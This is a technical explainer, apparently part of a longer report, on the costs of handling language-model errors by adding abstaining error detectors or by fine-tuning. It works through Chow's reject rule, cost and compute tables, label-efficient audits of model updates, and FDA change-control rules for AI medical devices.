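With 300 anchors, every case becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If an update rotates all the hidden states together, the angles don't change. In a test with two Qwen models, probes that use these angles lost less accuracy after fine-tuning than ordinary probes did.

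Detectors can even work on a model they weren't trained on. Bakker and Louizos trained a probe to predict from the first 128 tokens whether a solution to a competition mathematics problem would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on another model, the same as an ordinary probe trained on that model. An anchored probe trained on that model reached 0.82.

The method failed on GPT-OSS-20B, where transferred probes scored 0.52 on the same task. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.79, so its hidden states contained the information. Anchors reduce the need for refitting, but an operator still needs some graded answers from the new model to check whether a transferred probe works on it.

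## What does each fix cost?

Both fixes cost money to build, run and check, and neither removes every error. The choice between them depends on how harmful an abstention is compared with an error, and on how many questions the system answers before the model changes again.

### Chow's rule

Chow, one of the two researchers already studying the reject option in 1970, gave a simple rule for when to abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs $w$, an abstention costs $a$ and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, giving it costs $pw$ on average, and withholding it costs $a$. The system should therefore abstain when

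$$p > \frac{a}{w}.$$

If an error costs $10 and an abstention costs $2, the system should withhold any answer that is more than 20% likely to be wrong. If an abstention costs as much as an error, the system should never abstain.

The rule requires a probability, but many detectors supply only a ranking. An operator can still apply the rule by using graded answers to find the score at which a share $a/w$ of answers are wrong.

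In the 1,000-question example, the remaining errors and abstentions cost:

| System | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | $200w$ |
| With the detector | $80w + 150a$ |
| After the fine-tune | $150w$ |

The detector beats the fine-tune when $150a < 70w$, that is, when $a$ is below about $0.47w$. It beats doing nothing when $150a < 120w$, that is, when $a$ is below $0.8w$. Subtracting the error rate from accuracy amounts to setting $a = 0.5w$, just above the first break-even point, so the fine-tune scored slightly higher by that measure.

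The 0.8 is the share of all 150 withheld answers that were wrong. Some of those answers were probably much less likely to be wrong than others. If $a = 0.7w$, the abstentions save money as a group, but withholding an answer that is only 50% likely to be wrong still costs more than giving it. The operator would save more with a stricter threshold that withholds fewer answers.

These calculations also weight every error equally, but a new error may do more harm than an old one because users had come to rely on the right answer. If each of the fine-tune's 40 new errors counts as $2w$, its total rises to $190w$, and the detector has the lower total whenever $a$ is below about $0.73w$.

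### How traffic changes the choice

Suppose an error costs 10 dollars and an abstention costs 6. For every 1,000 questions, the detector then saves 300 dollars and the fine-tune saves 500. But suppose the detector costs 3,000 dollars to build and the fine-tune costs 15,000. The net savings in dollars are:

| Questions answered | Detector | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −1,500 | −12,500 |
| 30,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
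| 60,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 27,000 | 35,000 |

The operator should do nothing below 10,000 questions, use the detector between 10,000 and 60,000, and fine-tune the model above 60,000. If an abstention cost only 2 dollars, the detector would save 900 dollars per 1,000 questions and be a better choice than the fine-tune at any volume.

Running costs change these points. If the detector added 10 cents per question, it would need 15,000 questions to pay for itself, and the fine-tune's net savings would overtake the detector's at 40,000. Only questions that arrive before the next model change count towards these totals, because the operator may have to rebuild either fix after that change.

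### Labels and training data

A probe can need very few labels; Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only about 160 graded questions. Each label records only whether the model's answer was right, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs the right answer itself. This saves labeling time when an expert can spot a mistake faster than they can write a correction, but not when the operator already has an answer key.

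Setting a careful threshold can take more labeled data than fitting the probe. Jinyuan Zhang's veto and the fine-tuned models both used 1,354 training items, but the veto needed another 2,406 labeled questions to set its threshold.

To train a model to abstain using "I don't know" labels, the developer must first run it on the training questions to find out which ones it can't answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as costly and point out that the labels apply only to the version of the model that produced them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this step.

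### Computation

Running a detector takes anywhere from almost no compute to several times as much as generating the answer. The table gives rough estimates for a 7-billion-parameter model that reads a 50-token question and writes a 200-token answer, assuming two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

| Detector | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on 4,096 values | Less than a millionth of 1% |
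| Neural-network probe with 37 million parameters | 0.002% |
| P(True), with a 25-token follow-up question | 10% |
| Second model with 3 billion parameters reads the text | About 40% |
| Ten more answers for semantic entropy | 800%, plus the grouping |
| Second model with 72 billion parameters reads the text | About 1,000% |

The figure for P(True) assumes that the system has kept its calculations for the question and answer in memory. Otherwise, the model has to process both again, and the extra computation rises to about 110%. The second models cause less delay than their operation counts suggest, because a model can process many tokens at once but must generate them one at a time.

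Error detectors that use more computation aren't always much better. In Tan and colleagues' tests on self-consistent errors, a second model with 70 or 72 billion parameters raised the AUROC by only about 0.03 more than one with 3 billion, but used about 24 times as much computation. The answer probes that beat semantic entropy in Bhatnagar and colleagues' tests need only a tiny fraction as much computation to run.

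A detector that uses only the question can even save computation, which is why *Abstention is all you need* proposes one. If such a detector rejected 15% of questions before the model ran, it would save up to 15% of the computation used for answering.

Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it in ordinary use. In the Brazilian healthcare study, Abonizio and colleagues made three passes through 18 to 70 million tokens. By this estimate, each run used as much computation as answering 650,000 to 2.5 million questions of the length assumed in the table. Sampling ten extra answers to every question would use the same amount after about 80,000 to 315,000 questions, while a linear probe would never use nearly that much.

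The actual training cost is usually higher because developers try several settings before they find a good one. Reinforcement learning adds the cost of generating several answers to each training question. After training, though, a fine-tuned model of the same size costs no more to run than the original.

### People's time

When a person handles the withheld questions, the cost of an abstention depends on the person's time and accuracy. If reviewing a case costs $v$ and the reviewer is right with probability $h$, then

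$$a = v + (1-h)\,w.$$

Suppose a review takes three minutes at 40 dollars an hour, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and an error costs 10 dollars. Each abstention then costs 2 dollars for the reviewer's time plus an average of 1 dollar for the reviewer's errors. The total is 3 dollars, or $0.3w$, and at that cost the detector beats the fine-tune in the 1,000-question example. Reviewing the detector's 150 abstentions would take seven and a half hours.

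The value of $h$ should come from cases where the system withholds its prediction, which may be harder than average. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians made the right decision in only 55% of such cases. At that accuracy, an abstention would cost at least $0.45w$ even if the clinicians' time were free, which is almost the break-even point between the detector and the fine-tune.

A detector can add or remove work, depending on what people were doing before. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI could reduce reading work because radiologists would otherwise have read every mammogram in the routine way. If a model already answers every question without human help, adding a detector would create new review work for the operator.

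### Upkeep

A probe fitted to one version of a model may not work on the next, so each change to the model can mean grading, refitting and setting thresholds again. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals. But a probe refitted to the trained model largely kept its ability to detect errors, so the extra work was worthwhile.

Retraining needs upkeep too. If a supplier replaces the underlying model, a fine-tune of the old one doesn't carry over automatically, and the developer may have to repeat the training and the checks.

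A threshold applied outside the model takes less work when several applications share that model. A medical service and a trivia game could use the same model with different thresholds. With abstention training, the developer would have to check and maintain a separate model for each level of caution.

### Checking a retrained model

Before releasing a retrained model, an operator needs to know whether it is better than the old one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) points out that grading a random sample of answers from both versions wastes most of the labels. When the two versions give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so that question can't affect the difference in accuracy. The change in accuracy therefore can't be larger than the share of questions on which they disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of questions and the operator can tolerate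 a drop of one percentage point, the operator can approve the update without labeling any answers.

Balachandran tested a procedure based on this idea with a one-point tolerance. Of 1,672 audits of harmless updates, 56% needed no labels. Many of these updates, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely, hardly changed any answers. In the 163 audits where the versions disagreed too often to pass without labels, the procedure needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when it labeled questions at random. The procedure also caught 651 of 660 deliberately harmful updates within 5,000 inputs. The language models in these tests had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

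A fine-tune meant to fix errors will rarely pass a check without new labels. The one in the 1,000-question example corrected 90 wrong answers and spoiled 40 right ones, so it changed at least 13% of the answers. In Balachandran's tests, the number of labels needed rose by about 200 for each percentage point of disagreement between the old and new models. At that rate, an update that changed 13% of the answers without changing accuracy would need about 2,600 labels. An update that clearly improved accuracy should need fewer.

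An AI judge can reduce the number further. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, score each question as $Y=1$ if only the new version is right, $Y=-1$ if only the old one is, and $Y=0$ otherwise. The average of $Y$ is the change in accuracy. The judge predicts a value $m$ for every question, and people label a few questions to correct the judge's mistakes. Each label gives an estimate of the change,

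$$Z = \mu + \frac{Y-m}{r},$$

where $\mu$ is the judge's average prediction and $r$ is how often the method picks that question compared with picking at random. Labeling stops as soon as the evidence shows that accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a chosen tolerance.

Concentrating labels on the questions where the judge is unsure makes the method slow to reach a decision, because it has to allow for large errors on the questions it rarely picks, even if none ever occur. Suppose the judge predicts 0.98 for a question whose true value is −1, and the method picks such questions a tenth as often as random sampling would. That one label would shift the estimate by −19.8. Zhou and colleagues therefore pick each question often enough for the size of the error it could produce. In their simulations, the usual method of concentrating on uncertain questions needed 6.5 times as many labels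 on average as theirs.

They simulated updates with 3,000 questions, a five-point tolerance and at most a 5% chance of a wrong decision. The number of labels depended heavily on how many answers had to be compared:

| Answers that might differ | Labels per decision |
|---|---|
| 15% of questions | 23–159 |
| All questions | 128–1,535 |

The low figures are for accurate judges and clear-cut changes. The highest is for a judge that was 84% accurate and an improvement only two points above the tolerance. On real updates, Balachandran's method needed on average 2.6 times as many labels as Zhou and colleagues' method on one question set and 6.7 times as many on another.

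The second row of the table is more realistic for models that write free text, because two versions rarely use exactly the same words. In one of the real collections, the old and new systems gave identical answers to at most 10% of the questions. A veto doesn't change the wording of the answers it releases, so to count its lost answers in the 1,000-question example, the operator needs to grade only the 150 withheld ones.

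Both methods test the net change in accuracy, so neither counts losses, the answers that go from right to wrong. Grading only the answers that differ also reduces the grading needed to count them. Suppose the fine-tune changes the substance of 16% of all answers, and a quarter of those changes are losses. Grading about 290 of the changed answers would estimate the loss rate at 4% of all questions, give or take 0.8 points. A random sample of all questions would need about 2,300 to be as precise. With free text, the operator first needs a reliable way to tell changes in substance from changes in wording.

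### Changing a medical device

In regulated uses, the operator may also need permission to change the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a 510(k) application, which shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

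A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer get FDA authorization for specific changes in advance, then make them without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts.

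The testing can be expensive. According to the 2024 guidance, the test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. If each version were compared only with the one before it, five updates that each lost one point of accuracy could add up to a five-point loss. A manufacturer must not release a change under the plan if the new version fails the criteria set in advance and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure.

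One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms, and the plan limits how far its sensitivity may fall below the original's. The manufacturer can release the retrained model if it meets both targets. If the model also turns out to predict instability in advance, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise that ability. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, which also requires a new application.

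These tests mostly concern overall measures such as sensitivity, which can miss cases that the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether to rerun earlier patients' data through the updated model and how to tell users about clinically meaningful differences. A rerun would show which individual results had changed.

The guidance is nonbinding, but an authorized plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seize it.

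Adding a detector is also a modification. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) treats every software change as a design change, even if the manufacturer calls it a patch or a tweak. A change intended to significantly affect safety, for example by mitigating a known risk, will probably require a new 510(k). According to the law firm Sidley (2017), the guidance's flowchart also includes a question about new or modified risk controls that could result in significant harm.

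A detector that withholds unreliable diagnoses seems to fit both descriptions, so the manufacturer probably still has to submit an application even if it leaves the model's weights alone. The FDA also tells manufacturers to consider unintended consequences. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, for example, clinicians omitted more necessary treatments when the system hid its predictions.

A manufacturer could try to include a detector or a range of thresholds in its change control plan. None of the worked examples in the 2024 guidance does this, but several cover retraining. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss a proposed plan with its reviewers before applying.

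The rules for generative models are still unsettled. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how device manufacturers should detect and respond to updates to models supplied by other companies, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper mentions contracts and technical controls as possible safeguards. It is not yet policy, but it makes clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the supplied model itself. A supplier's update could therefore leave the manufacturer with the cost of rechecking the whole device, including any detector.
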